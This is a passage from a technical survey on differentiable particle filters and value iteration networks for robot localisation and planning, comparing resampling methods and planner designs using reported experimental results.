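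1. **Move.** Each particle gets its own noisy version of the measured action, a + f(a, ε), where ε is a random number and f is a small network. The equations of motion, or a second network, then move the particle accordingly. Because the random number comes from outside the network, the gradient can pass through f, which learns how much noise each kind of movement needs.
2. **Weight.** A convolutional network condenses the camera image into 128 numbers. Another network takes these and a particle's position and outputs a score, which becomes the particle's weight.
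3. **Resample.** The filter draws a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Good guesses appear several times and bad ones vanish.

At the start, the robot could be anywhere in the maze, and if particles were scattered evenly, few would be near its true position. Another network therefore proposes particles directly from the image. The share of proposed particles falls by 30% at each step, so resampled particles soon make up most of the set.

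The loss needs one more device. It should reward a high belief in the true state, but a finite set of points almost never contains that state exactly. Jonschkowski and colleagues therefore replace each particle by a small bell curve and add them up:

b(s*) = Σ wᵢ · N(s*; sᵢ, σ²)

Here s* is the true state and N is the height at s* of a bell curve centred on particle i. The gradient of log b(s*) moves nearby particles closer to the truth and raises their weights. Someone has to choose the width σ. In the disc task, Kloss and colleagues got the smallest tracking errors with a variance of 0.25 but the best uncertainty estimates with a variance of 1.

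### The maze experiments

Jonschkowski and colleagues tested the filter in three simulated mazes of 10 by 5, 15 by 9 and 20 by 13 cells. The robot received colour images of 24 by 24 pixels with added noise, and its movement readings had random errors of about 10%. It had no map, so the measurement network had to learn from images and true positions what each part of the maze looked like. They trained the filter with 100 particles to save time and tested it with 1,000.

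The LSTM baseline used the same convolutional network for images, followed by two LSTM layers of 512 units each. Both methods trained on between 16 and 1,000 journeys. The filter outperformed the LSTM in all three mazes and at every amount of data, and it did as well with 125 journeys as the LSTM did with 1,000.

Unexpectedly, the filter's advantage over the LSTM did not fade with more training data, unlike that of Jonschkowski's classifier. The filter's error relative to the LSTM's mostly fell as the training set grew, ending at between a tenth and a third of the LSTM's error. Jonschkowski and colleagues concluded that the filter's structure reduced variance without adding bias. A filter with separately trained models, however, stopped improving after about 125 journeys, because more data made its models more accurate but no better suited to filtering.

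The two methods were trained with different losses. The LSTM minimised its squared error, which encourages an estimate halfway between two equally likely corridors, whereas the filter could spread its belief over both. This may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage early in each journey, before the robot had seen enough images to determine its location.

### When the robot behaves differently

The most informative of these experiments changed how the robot moved. In the recordings described so far, it explored, heading for open space and choosing one action in ten at random. For a second set, it followed the shortest path to a random goal, again with some random actions. Jonschkowski and colleagues trained on one kind of behaviour and tested on the other, in the middle-sized maze and with 1,000 journeys:

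| Training journeys | Test journeys | Filter | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Exploring | 1.6% | 6% |
| Exploring | Shortest paths | 5% | 83% |
| Shortest paths | Shortest paths | under 1% | 8% |
| Shortest paths | Exploring | 26% | 85% |
| Both | Exploring | 3% | 12% |
| Both | Shortest paths | 1% | 6% |

The LSTM had learned to infer the position partly from the robot's actions. If a robot drives faster in long hallways than in small rooms, its speed is a clue to where it is, and using this clue lowers the training error. The clue becomes unreliable as soon as the robot drives differently. The filter cannot use it, because actions enter the filter only through the motion model, which shifts particles from their current positions.

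The filter's error rose to 26% when it was trained on shortest paths and tested on exploration. A filter with separately trained models also did badly in this test, at 35%, so end-to-end training is unlikely to be the cause. Jonschkowski and colleagues suspect that a robot following shortest paths never visits some of the places an exploring robot sees. The filter has to learn what places look like from data, so its built-in algorithm cannot make up for the missing ones.

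Training on both kinds of journey brought the LSTM back to 12% and 6%, so varied data can make up for much of the missing constraint. The LSTM still made several times as many errors as the filter, even though it had seen both test behaviours in training. Covering every behaviour a robot might later adopt would be much harder.

### Driving and pushing

The simulated mazes suit particle filters because they require tracking several hypotheses at once. Jonschkowski and colleagues therefore also used KITTI, a public dataset recorded from a real car, where a Kalman filter should do well. The task is to track the car from a known starting point using its camera. The test roads are new, so the images don't reveal the car's absolute position. The filter instead estimates speed and turning rate and adds them up over time. The dataset has eleven drives totalling 40 minutes, and the researchers tested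 on each drive in turn after training on the other ten.

Over stretches of 100 time steps, the end-to-end particle filter had a position error of 0.147 metres per metre travelled, against 0.206 for the filter of Haarnoja and colleagues. Its heading error was 0.065 degrees per metre, against 0.080, and fell to 0.050 when the models were trained separately first and then end to end. On a mixture of stretches of up to 800 steps, the particle filter's position error was 0.167, against 0.180 for the other filter. This difference means little because the particle filter's figure has a standard error of 0.038.

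Kloss and colleagues, who wrote their own versions of four kinds of filter, could not reproduce the particle filter's results on this dataset. One of the eleven drives is on a highway, at speeds not found in the other drives, and all their filters did badly on it. They mostly left it out, and the remaining differences between the filters were too small to be significant. With so few drives, the results can depend more on which drives are included than on which filter is used.

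Their comparison is broader than the earlier ones because it tests all the filters on the same three tasks: the disc, the car, and an object that a robot arm pushes across a table. A particle filter with a learned likelihood was the most accurate on the disc and the car. On the pushing task, where the state has ten dimensions, it did worse than the LSTM, while the other filters did better.

On the disc task, an LSTM with two layers of 512 units matched the filters but needed far more parameters. On the car task, none of the LSTMs they tried worked well, though they acknowledge that more experienced users might train better ones. Their evidence therefore supports only the claim that the filter's structure makes good performance much easier to reach with a small dataset and ordinary effort.

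### Why learned filters overestimate noise

In the maze experiments, a motion model trained on its own reproduced the true noise of the movement sensor, while one trained end to end exaggerated it. Engineers who tune filters by hand have long exaggerated noise too, because filters with realistic noise settings often work worse.

When a Kalman filter's motion model has errors, the assumed motion noise that gives the best tracking is higher than the true noise, because it accounts for those errors as well as for real randomness. Suppose a robot drifts one centimetre to the left at every step and its motion model does not include the drift. With a gain of K, the estimate settles (1 − K)/K centimetres from the truth, which is 4 centimetres at K = 0.2 and 1 centimetre at K = 0.5. Higher assumed motion noise raises the gain, so the filter corrects more of the model's mistake at each step, but it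 also lets in more of the sensor's noise.

There is another reason to spread the particles widely in a particle filter. If they spread too little, none may end up near the true position, and the measurement update can only select from existing particles. A wider spread wastes some particles but makes it more likely that others land near the true position.

Kloss and colleagues found that the effect depends on the loss. All their filters tended to overestimate motion noise when trained on the squared error of the estimate, which ignores the filter's uncertainty. A loss that scores the whole belief penalises an exaggerated spread. In the disc task, filters trained on such a loss learned motion noise close to the true value if they could vary their measurement noise from image to image. A robot that has to detect when it is lost needs a loss that scores the whole belief, even if its estimates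 become somewhat less accurate.

They also tested which parts of the filter gain from end-to-end training by first training every model separately on the driving data, then continuing end to end with only some of them. Adjusting only the noise models improved both the accuracy and the uncertainty estimates in most cases. Adjusting only the sensor and motion models made the extended Kalman filter and the particle filter worse. The benefit thus came mainly from the noise models, which determine how much weight the filter gives each source and are also the hardest to measure directly.

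### Why resampling blocks the gradient

Without resampling, a particle filter soon fails because each update multiplies the weights by new likelihoods, until a few particles have nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², measures this concentration. It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when one particle has all the weight.

If particle A has weight 0.7 and particle B has weight 0.3, resampling draws two new particles, each a copy of A with probability 0.7 and otherwise a copy of B, and gives both a weight of one half. If the weight of A rises to 0.71, the same random numbers almost always produce the same two copies with the same weights. As with the discrete choices described earlier, the output stays constant except for occasional jumps, so no gradient from a later error passes through resampling to the network that assigned the weights.

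When the gradient stops at resampling, as in the particle filter of Jonschkowski and colleagues, the filter learns from the error at each time step separately. This is acceptable if the training data contain the true state at every step. Jonschkowski and colleagues noted that learning without true states would need gradients over many steps, since a single image gives too little information about the state. Researchers have since proposed several ways to compute such gradients.

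**Soft resampling**, from the Particle Filter Networks of Karkus, Hsu and Lee, draws particles from a mixture of the weights and a uniform distribution. Among n particles, one with weight w is drawn with probability q = ξw + (1 − ξ)/n, and its copy gets the weight w/(nq) to correct for the changed probability. Suppose particles A and B have weights 0.7 and 0.3. With ξ = 0.7, A is drawn with probability 0.64, and its copies weigh 0.55, while copies of B weigh 0.42. The new weights change smoothly with the old ones, so part of the gradient is kept, but it still leaves out how a change in the old weights would change which particles are drawn. Lowering ξ keeps more of the gradient but draws more unlikely particles.

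**Optimal transport resampling**, which Corenflos and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the random draw with a calculation. It finds the way to redistribute the weights evenly that moves weight as little as possible, and smooths the solution to make it differentiable. If A is at position 0 and B at 10, then without smoothing one new particle lands at 0. The other combines the remaining 0.2 of A's weight with the 0.3 of B's and lands at 6. The average position stays at 3, as it should. But if 0 and 10 are in two separate corridors, the second particle is now inside the wall between them.

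**Stop-gradient resampling**, published by Scibior and Wood in 2021, does not change the filter's output. A copy of a particle with weight w gets the weight w/(n·⊥[w]), where ⊥ means that the value in brackets is treated as a constant during differentiation. The new weight is always 1/n, but its derivative with respect to w is 1/(nw), or about 0.71 for particle A. This amounts to the score-function estimator. Its bias vanishes as the number of particles grows, but it is noisy. A version that needs more computation reduces the noise by considering every particle that each new one could have come from.

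### How the fixes compare

Brady, Cox and colleagues (2025) implemented these methods in the software package *PyDPF*, along with kernel resampling, which draws new particles from a smoothed version of the cloud. They measured the spread of the gradient on a simple model of share-price volatility. They then trained each filter on 900 journeys through a simulated maze of 2,000 by 1,300 units, with the robot's starting position unknown, and measured the error in position at the end of the journey.

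| Resampling method | Spread of the gradient | Final error in the maze | Training and testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stops | 0.035 | 302 | 13 minutes |
| Soft | 0.38 | 247 | 15 minutes |
| Stop-gradient | 1.2 | 377 | 14 minutes |
| Stop-gradient, all ancestors | 0.48 | 357 | 14 minutes |
| Kernel | 0.35 | 565 | 15 minutes |
| Optimal transport | 13 | 1,212 | 92 minutes |

Methods with better theoretical guarantees did worse here. Stopping the gradient, the crudest option, came second. Optimal transport has a correct gradient in the limit of many particles, but Brady and colleagues found no settings at which its training converged. Its error of 1,212 in the table is far higher than the error of about 690 that always answering with the centre would give if the robot's positions were spread evenly over the maze. Corenflos and colleagues had made the method work in the same simulator,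 though on a considerably easier version of the task.

When the same group learned all three parameters of the volatility model from the observed prices alone, the crude method was again competitive. Its error in one parameter was 0.036, against 0.09 to 0.74 for the other methods. For a small model and a simple filter, a steady gradient with a large bias evidently worked better than a noisy one with a small bias.

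Soft resampling did best at a different task, learning where to place new particles in a problem with 25 state dimensions. It came six times closer to the best possible placement than the filter whose gradient stops. Information from later steps helps here because a badly placed particle often causes errors only later.

Kloss and colleagues, however, found that soft resampling brought hardly any benefit in their disc task, and that resampling at every step worked better than resampling less often. They started each test near the true state and had a loss at every step, so each image could correct the filter almost on its own. In the maze of Brady and colleagues, single images were ambiguous and the filter had to combine many of them. This difference probably explains the disagreement. Kloss and colleagues did find that longer training sequences, up to about ten steps, helped all their filters,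 partly because longer sequences give errors time to build up.

Newer methods are designed to provide both a usable gradient and a good set of particles. *Towards Differentiable Resampling* (Zhu et al., 2020) replaces the resampling step with a neural network that maps one set of particles to another. The network outperformed traditional resampling on synthetic data and in a simulated localisation task. However, a learned resampler keeps less of the original algorithm, since nothing in its design guarantees that the new particles represent the same belief as the old ones.

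*Diffusion differentiable resampling* (Andersson and Zhao, 2025) avoids this problem with a procedure that needs no training and is provably correct in the limit. It outperformed earlier differentiable methods in several of the paper's filtering tests. *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (Cumlin and Chatterjee, 2026) starts from the version of resampling that most engineers use, which lays the weights end to end and picks particles at evenly spaced points along the line. It softens the choice with a temperature. The bias shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, and the method needs much less computation than optimal transport because it has no iterative solver. In tests on simulated systems and recorded handwriting, it did as well as or better than the alternatives.

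### Learning where to put the particles

Resampling can only copy existing particles. If the prediction step puts nearly all of them in places inconsistent with the next image, resampling copies the few others many times, and the particles lose their variety. A better proposal (the rule that generates new particles) would use the image to decide where to place them.

*DiffPF* (Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses a diffusion model for this, a generative network that starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce a sample from the learned distribution. The filter first moves its particles with the motion model, as usual. The diffusion model then generates a new set of particles from the moved particles and the image. The new particles all have equal weight, so the filter needs no weighting or resampling, and the gradient problem disappears.

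In the three mazes, the new filter's final position errors were 12, 11 and 26 units, against 46, 103 and 182 for the best earlier filter. It used only 20 particles and ran at about 45 updates per second. On the driving data, its position error was 0.126 metres per metre travelled, against 0.168 for the best of the filters of Kloss and colleagues. In the maze journeys, unlike those of 2018, the robot had exact information about its own movement. Once a filter had found the robot's position, it could therefore follow the robot with little further help, which probably made the small errors in the mazes possible.

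Wan and Zhao also removed the prediction step and let the diffusion model work from the images alone. In the mazes, the error rose more than tenfold, to between 137 and 415 units, so the diffusion model did not make up for the missing step. The update step, however, has become an ordinary learned function. Bayes' rule no longer determines how the image changes the belief, and the network can combine particles and images in any way that lowers the training loss. The experiments did not test a change in the robot's behaviour, which is where the LSTM failed.

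A more conservative design keeps the update exact. Srivastava and Darve (2026), in *Learning to Bias*, assume that the motion and measurement models are already known and train a network q only to propose particles. For a given old particle and a new observation, the network outputs a bell curve from which the filter draws the new particle. The filter then corrects the weight for the way it chose the particle:

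w ∝ w_old · p(o | s) · p(s | s_old) / q(s | s_old, o)

If the network proposes a position too often, the filter lowers that position's weight in proportion. A mediocre network wastes particles, but with enough of them the filter still converges to the right belief, provided that the network has some chance of proposing every position that could be correct. Training uses simulated single steps and never runs the filter, so it doesn't require differentiating through resampling.

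In a test with four landmarks and 10,000 particles, the standard filter had an effective sample size of about 8. The learned proposal raised it to about 2,290, more than halved the error, and increased the running time only from 18 to 23 seconds. But a Kalman-type filter that represents its bell curve by samples was just as accurate, because the belief in this task has a single peak, and it took less than a second.

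The learned proposal did much better than the Kalman-type filter when the robot measured only its distance to one landmark and could not tell at first which of two mirror-image places it was in. The Kalman-type filter spread its Gaussian over both places, and its error was more than 40 times as large. The hardest test had 20 state dimensions and four distance readings, with no indication of which landmark each came from. With 50,000 particles, the learned proposal had an effective sample size of about 6,600, compared with 1,100 for the standard filter. A rival method that searches for good positions by brute force reached 15,000 but took ten times as long. With the learned proposal, the region meant to contain the true state 90% of the time did so in only 18% of steps. That region is computed by fitting a single Gaussian to the particles, which works badly when the belief has several peaks,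 but the standard filter scored zero on the same measure.

Exact weights correct for a bad proposal but not for a wrong model. If the equations for the robot's movement or sensors are wrong, the filter converges to the answer those equations imply, which may not match the real robot. End-to-end training can compensate for such errors, as the exaggerated noise in the maze experiments showed.

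## Value iteration as a convolutional network

A filter estimates where a robot is, but the robot also has to choose where to go. A move that looks good now may lead to a dead end twenty moves later, and value iteration takes such delayed consequences into account. On a grid map, its central update consists of two operations that convolutional networks already perform.

### Markov decision processes

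Value iteration solves Markov decision processes, which have a set of states s and a set of actions a. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward R(s, a) measures how good that action is in that state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, the same assumption that makes a Bayes filter optimal. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount.

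The value V*(s) of a state is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent can expect when it starts there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)]

The sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration starts from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and applies the right-hand side again and again:

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′)

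Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Qₙ(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each iteration multiplies the largest error in V by γ or less, so the values converge to V*. The best action in each state is then the one with the highest Q.

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end. The robot collects a reward of 1 in the goal cell, and the episode ends there. All other rewards are zero, every move succeeds, and γ is 0.9.

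| Iteration | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The values spread one cell per iteration, so for a robot in cell 1, moving right has no higher value than moving left until the fifth iteration. The number of iterations therefore has to grow with the path length, whatever the discount.

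### The update as two layers

On a grid map, V is an image with one number per cell. A single move reaches only neighbouring cells, so only they contribute to the sum. If moves also work the same way everywhere, the transition probability depends only on the displacement d from the old cell to the new one. The sum then becomes

Σ wₐ(d) · V(s + d), with wₐ(d) = γ · Pₐ(d)

This is a convolution of the value image with a three-by-three kernel wₐ. Suppose the action "go right" succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Its kernel has weight 0.72 for the right-hand neighbour, 0.18 for the cell itself, and zero for the other seven cells.

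Each action has its own kernel, which produces one output image, or channel. Adding the action's reward gives Q. The largest value across the channels at each cell is the next V. Repeating the convolution and the maximum K times with the same weights performs K iterations.

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a trainable planner on this correspondence. Their planning module takes the reward map R and the current value map V together and applies learned kernels to both:

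Qₐ = wᴿₐ ∗ R + wⱽₐ ∗ V, V ← maxₐ Qₐ

Here ∗ stands for convolution. The maximum needs no relaxation because the network passes on the value of the best action rather than the choice of action. That value changes continuously, and backpropagation sends its gradient to the channel with the largest value.

The learned weights don't have to be probabilities, and the channels don't have to match the robot's real moves. Later researchers have used 100 or more channels for robots that can move in only four directions. The decision problem the network solves can therefore differ from the real one, as long as it is useful for solving the real one.

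The planning module sits between two learned parts. A small convolutional network first turns an image of the map and the goal into the reward map. After planning, a final layer turns the Q values at the robot's current cell into a probability for each move. That cell's Q values are enough because the planning iterations have already brought in information from the rest of the map. In training, the loss compares the move probabilities with an expert's move, and the gradient passes back through all K iterations to the reward network.

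### The experiments of 2016

Tamar and colleagues trained their network to copy the moves along shortest paths on grids with randomly placed obstacles. They tested it on new maps against two reactive networks, which choose a move from an image without any built-in planning. One was an ordinary convolutional network with five convolutional layers. The other was a fully convolutional network, a design for labelling every pixel of an image, and its first filter covered the whole map. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

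| Map size | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The three networks chose single moves about equally well. On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network disagreed with the expert in 9% of cases and the value iteration network in 11%, yet the fully convolutional network failed eight times as often. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the value iteration network makes its errors where they matter less. Some disagreements are probably harmless, since a grid often has several equally short paths.

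A deep enough convolutional network could in principle carry out the same computation. To test whether it would learn to, the researchers gave each of the K layers its own weights. This larger hypothesis space still contains everything the original network can do. They trained both versions on 16×16 maps:

| Share of the training data | Same weights in every layer | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
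| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The constraint helped most when data were scarce, as one would expect of a good prior. However, the test covers only the repetition of one step, which is common to all recurrent networks, so it gives little evidence about whether that step should be the value iteration update.

When the networks learned by trial and error instead of copying an expert, the value iteration network succeeded on 82.5% of 16×16 maps and the convolutional network on 33.1%. In a task that required moving a particle with continuous forces, the value iteration network planned on a coarse 16×16 grid, and a second network turned the plan into forces. On new maps, the particle ended 0.35 units from the goal on average, compared with 0.59 for a reactive network. The difference was smaller on the 200 training maps (0.30 compared with 0.39), so the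 planner mainly improved generalisation.

Given the map, a conventional planner can solve the grid mazes exactly, and the demonstrations come from its solutions. The mazes therefore test whether a network can learn to plan. A learned planner could be useful where no map is available in a form that a conventional planner can use.

Tamar and colleagues came closer to that situation with overhead photographs of Mars. The network had to find paths that avoid slopes of ten degrees or more, and it learned only from examples of shortest paths, without elevation data. It succeeded in 84.8% of trials. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise steep terrain, using the elevation data as labels, and gave its map to an ordinary planner, which succeeded in 90.3% of trials. The value iteration network did well for a network trained without obstacle labels, but the separate classifier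 and planner were better where labels exist.

The method extends from grids to any set of states with known connections. In a search task on a simplified Wikipedia for schools, with over 6,000 pages, an agent had to follow links to a page described by a four-sentence query. The network planned on a graph of the top two levels of categories, less than 3% of the pages, and used the result to choose links. Starting from the root page, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, against 1,025 for a reactive network. Starting from random pages, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000, against 304. Planning helped slightly from random pages, where the agent may first have to go back up the tree, but there is little to plan from the root, where the wording of each link already points towards the goal.

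### Walls and the fixed kernel

The derivation assumed that moves work the same way everywhere, which is false beside a wall. The network uses the same kernel there as in an open room, so it cannot represent a blocked move. Instead, it learns to assign a large negative reward to wall cells, which makes the planner avoid them.

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) explain in *Value Propagation Networks* that this workaround depends on the size of the map. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 0.01 and the network has learned a penalty of 0.5 for entering a wall. Ignoring the discount, a path through the wall gets a higher value than the way around it if the detour adds more than 50 moves. Small training maps may have no detours that long, in which case training would not correct the wall penalty.

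Nardelli and colleagues therefore let the map determine how values spread. In their simplest network, each cell has a learned reward r and a learned propagation factor p, both between 0 and 1. An iteration replaces the cell's value v with

max(v, p · v′ + (1 − p) · r)

where v′ is the highest value among the neighbours. In the corridor, r = 1 at the goal, r = 0 elsewhere and p = 0.9 give the same values as before: 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A wall cell with p = 0 and r = 0 always has the value zero. Because negative rewards do not exist in this network, blocking is the only way to represent a wall.

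The network learned by trial and error on small maps, without demonstrations from a planner. On 64×64 maps it reached the goal in every trial, while a value iteration network succeeded in 4%. This baseline may be somewhat weak, since it reached only 63.6% on the original 16×16 maps, where Tamar and colleagues had reported 82.5% for trial-and-error learning. But the gap on 64×64 maps is far too large to be explained by a weak baseline. The fix assumes that each move leads to a definite neighbouring cell, which is a stronger prior than the original network's.

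### Gated Path Planning Networks

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) instead removed most of the algorithm. They observed that a value iteration network is a recurrent network with an unusual nonlinearity, the maximum over channels, and a memory of one number per cell. They replaced the update with that of an LSTM, whose gates control what each cell keeps and overwrites, and gave each cell a memory of 150 numbers. They also supplied the reward map only at the start, because supplying it at every iteration hardly helped.

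As in value iteration, each cell repeatedly combines information from its neighbours, with the same weights at every position and in every iteration. But nothing in the network has to represent a value, and no step picks a best action.

Lee and colleagues compared the two designs on 15×15 mazes, searching over kernel sizes and numbers of iterations for each. They measured the share of starting positions from which the network found a path of the shortest possible length. For a robot that can move in four directions, the results were:

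| Training mazes | Value iteration network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% |

The network with less structure was ahead throughout, and by the widest margin with the fewest mazes, where value iteration should have had its greatest advantage if it were a helpful prior. The pattern was less clear for a robot that drives forward and turns, where the gated network led by half a point with 10,000 mazes and by one point with 100,000.

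Lee and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The built-in structure may not help generalisation at all, or it may help but make the network so hard to train that the benefit disappears. In their conclusion they lean towards the first, stating that the inductive biases of value iteration networks are not necessary for a good path planner.

Their own measurements considerably support the second. The value iteration network's accuracy often swung between passes through the training data. With 100,000 mazes, its results varied by up to 1.5 points across random starting weights, against about 0.1 for the gated network. Larger kernels should let information travel further per iteration, and the gated network improved from 97.6% to 99.2% when the kernels grew from 3×3 to 11×11. The value iteration network fell from 93.4% to 87.6%, even though a large kernel whose outer weights are zero is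 equivalent to a small one.

In the appendix, Lee and colleagues tested a version that uses the map to compute a separate kernel for every cell, so it can represent blocked moves and exact value iteration. It found shortest paths from only 75.1% of positions, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. Exact value iteration found them from 94.2% with the same 20 iterations. Since the network can represent this better solution, the gap is a training problem.

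The same test shows why a gated network can beat the algorithm it replaced. Twenty iterations of exact value iteration cannot solve mazes whose paths are longer than about twenty moves. The gated network reached 98.9% with 20 iterations, partly because its 11×11 kernels carry information up to five cells per iteration.

The 2018 results therefore show that the original network was a poor way to use the value iteration prior. The prior itself may still be sound, because the fixed kernel misrepresented walls and training was unstable. Testing the prior separately from these flaws requires a network that is closer to the real algorithm and trainable.

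### Training hundreds of layers

Paths in a 15×15 maze are mostly short, and longer ones need more layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Highway Value Iteration Networks* that the original network's performance collapses when it has many layers. In 25×25 mazes, with a robot that drives forward and turns, a 30-layer version solved 98.8% of tasks with paths of up to 60 steps, while a 150-layer version solved 0.2%.

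They trace part of the problem to the maximum. As the values converge, every layer picks the same channel, so the gradient reaches only a few of the weights. They measured the entropy of the channel choices across layers, which is zero if all layers pick the same one. It was 0.63 in a 60-layer network and 0.00 in a 300-layer one.

Their highway network changes the planning module in three ways:

- **Exploration.** During training, some layers follow a randomly chosen action at each cell instead of the best one, which sends gradients through other channels.
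- **Filtering.** The network compares the explored value with the value before exploration and keeps the larger, so that a bad random action cannot lower the estimate.
- **Skip connections.** Each block of layers outputs a weighted average of the values at its different depths, which gives the gradient a shorter way back.

The design follows a modified form of value iteration that provably converges to the correct values whatever actions it explores. In 25×25 mazes, a 300-layer version solved 90.1% of tasks with paths of 130 to 230 steps. The original network solved 7.9% at its best depth, and the gated network solved less than 3%. A network with ordinary skip connections but neither of the other two changes solved 17.5%. On paths of 60 to 130 steps, the original network solved 49% and the gated network 29%, whereas the gated network did better in the 2018 comparison. The researchers suggest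 that a general-purpose recurrent network learns patterns that suffice for short paths but does not learn to plan.

### Transitions that depend on the map

A largely overlapping team, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), also corrected the transition kernel in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*. Their dynamic transition value iteration network (DT-VIN) computes each cell's kernel from the map around it, as the unstable 2018 version did. A single convolutional layer reads a three-by-three patch of the map and outputs nine transition weights for each of four actions. This takes 4 × 81 = 324 weights, compared with 36 for one fixed kernel per action, which is still very few for a neural network.

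Two further changes make the network trainable. A softmax turns the nine weights for each action into probabilities that add up to 1. Without the softmax, the gradient grew until the parameters overflowed, and the network failed every task. Because the weights add up to 1, there is also no discount, which helps on long paths. With γ = 0.9, a cell 1,800 moves from the goal would have a value of about 10⁻⁸², too small for the number formats that neural networks normally use. Without a discount, the learned reward map has to penalize longer routes.

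The other change is an extra loss on the intermediate layers. If the shortest path from the robot to the goal has length l, information from the goal reaches the robot after about l iterations, and every later layer should give the right move. The loss therefore compares the output of every tenth layer from l onwards with the expert's move. Short tasks then train the early layers directly, without passing the gradient back through thousands of later layers.

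On 100×100 mazes, the team trained DT-VIN with 5,000 layers. For each rival, they chose the best result among the depths they tested, which was 600 layers in every case:

| Shortest path | DT-VIN | Highway network | Gated network | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 600 steps | 99.98% | 69.12% | 75.72% | 45.05% |
| 600 to 1,200 steps | 99.56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,200 to 1,800 steps | 88.65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

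The zeros overstate the difference between the designs, because 600 layers of small kernels hardly reach that far and the gated network needed too much memory to go deeper. The 35×35 mazes are a fairer comparison. On paths of 200 to 300 steps, DT-VIN solved 99.8%, the highway network solved 54.4%, and the other two solved none.

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of DT-VIN one at a time, using 600 layers on the 35×35 mazes. Performance dropped sharply with a fixed kernel in place of the dynamic one. It also dropped without the intermediate loss, and even more when that loss applied to every layer regardless of path length. This is probably because applying the loss everywhere penalizes early layers for errors on goals whose information cannot yet have reached them. Longer paths needed more layers, as the corridor example predicts. A 300-layer network did much better than a 100-layer one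 on paths of 200 steps, and paths of 300 steps needed 600 layers.

The intermediate loss requires the length of the shortest path for every training example, which the team precomputed with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard exact method. This takes no extra computation when a planner already supplies the demonstrations, but a robot learning by trial and error would have to estimate the length. The competing models were trained without these lengths, so the comparison does not show how well a gated network would do with a similar loss.

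DT-VIN nevertheless weakens the 2018 conclusion, because it is closer to real value iteration than the original network and succeeds on paths where the gated network fails completely. The earlier attempt at map-dependent kernels lacked the softmax and the intermediate loss, which suggests that its poor results came from training.

With 600 layers on 35×35 mazes, DT-VIN used 53 gigabytes of memory and trained for 12 hours, while the gated network used 182 gigabytes and trained for 4 hours. The original network used 4 gigabytes and trained for 8 hours. In the version published in 2025, Wang and colleagues added tests on continuous control and lunar rover navigation.

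DT-VIN also did best in a 3D maze from the video game Doom, where the input was first-person views from every position. An image network first predicted the layout of the maze, and the planner then worked on that prediction. An ordinary planner could also use the predicted layout, as one did in the Mars experiment.

### Differentiating the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation is a fixed-point equation, so implicit differentiation can replace unrolling. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (Zhao, Xu and Wong, 2022) applies implicit differentiation to the original network and two variants, a gated network made entirely of convolutions and a network that builds in the symmetry of a grid under rotations and reflections.

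The backward pass solved its linear system in about 15 iterations on both 15×15 and 49×49 maps, regardless of the number of forward iterations. On 75×75 maps, the unrolled gated network did not fit into 11 gigabytes of memory at any depth. The implicit version trained with 120 forward iterations and succeeded on nearly all maps.

The networks also planned motions for a robot arm with two joints. If the axes of a grid are the two joint angles, each arm posture is a cell and each posture that hits an obstacle is a wall, so planning a motion becomes solving a maze. On an 18×18 grid, with 20 degrees per cell, the implicit gated network succeeded in 97.3% of cases, compared with 79.7% for the unrolled one, averaged over runs with 30, 50 and 80 iterations. The gain came mostly from fewer failed training runs.

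The plain value iteration network did not benefit from implicit differentiation. On the same task, the implicit version scored 80.5% and the unrolled version 89.7%. The implicit version also did worse on a finer grid and on navigation from images. The network is limited by its fixed kernel, a limitation that a better gradient cannot remove.

Implicit differentiation requires value iteration to converge. It always does with true probabilities and a discount, but it may not with learned weights. If the weights in a kernel add up to more than 1, an iteration can increase the errors. Zhao and colleagues found that with only about ten forward iterations, the values were too far from the fixed point and the implicit versions lost more accuracy than the unrolled ones. They recommend unrolling for short problems.

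They also trained on 15×15 maps and tested on maps of up to 99×99 with the same number of iterations. Every network succeeded less often on larger maps, and networks trained with the two ways of computing gradients generalised about equally well. The way gradients are computed in training does not change how far values spread when the trained network runs.

### Planning with an uncertain state

All these networks assume that the robot knows its own position and the goal's. When it doesn't, it has to plan with a belief, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Exact planning is then impractical for all but very small problems, because the planner must consider every possible belief instead of every state.

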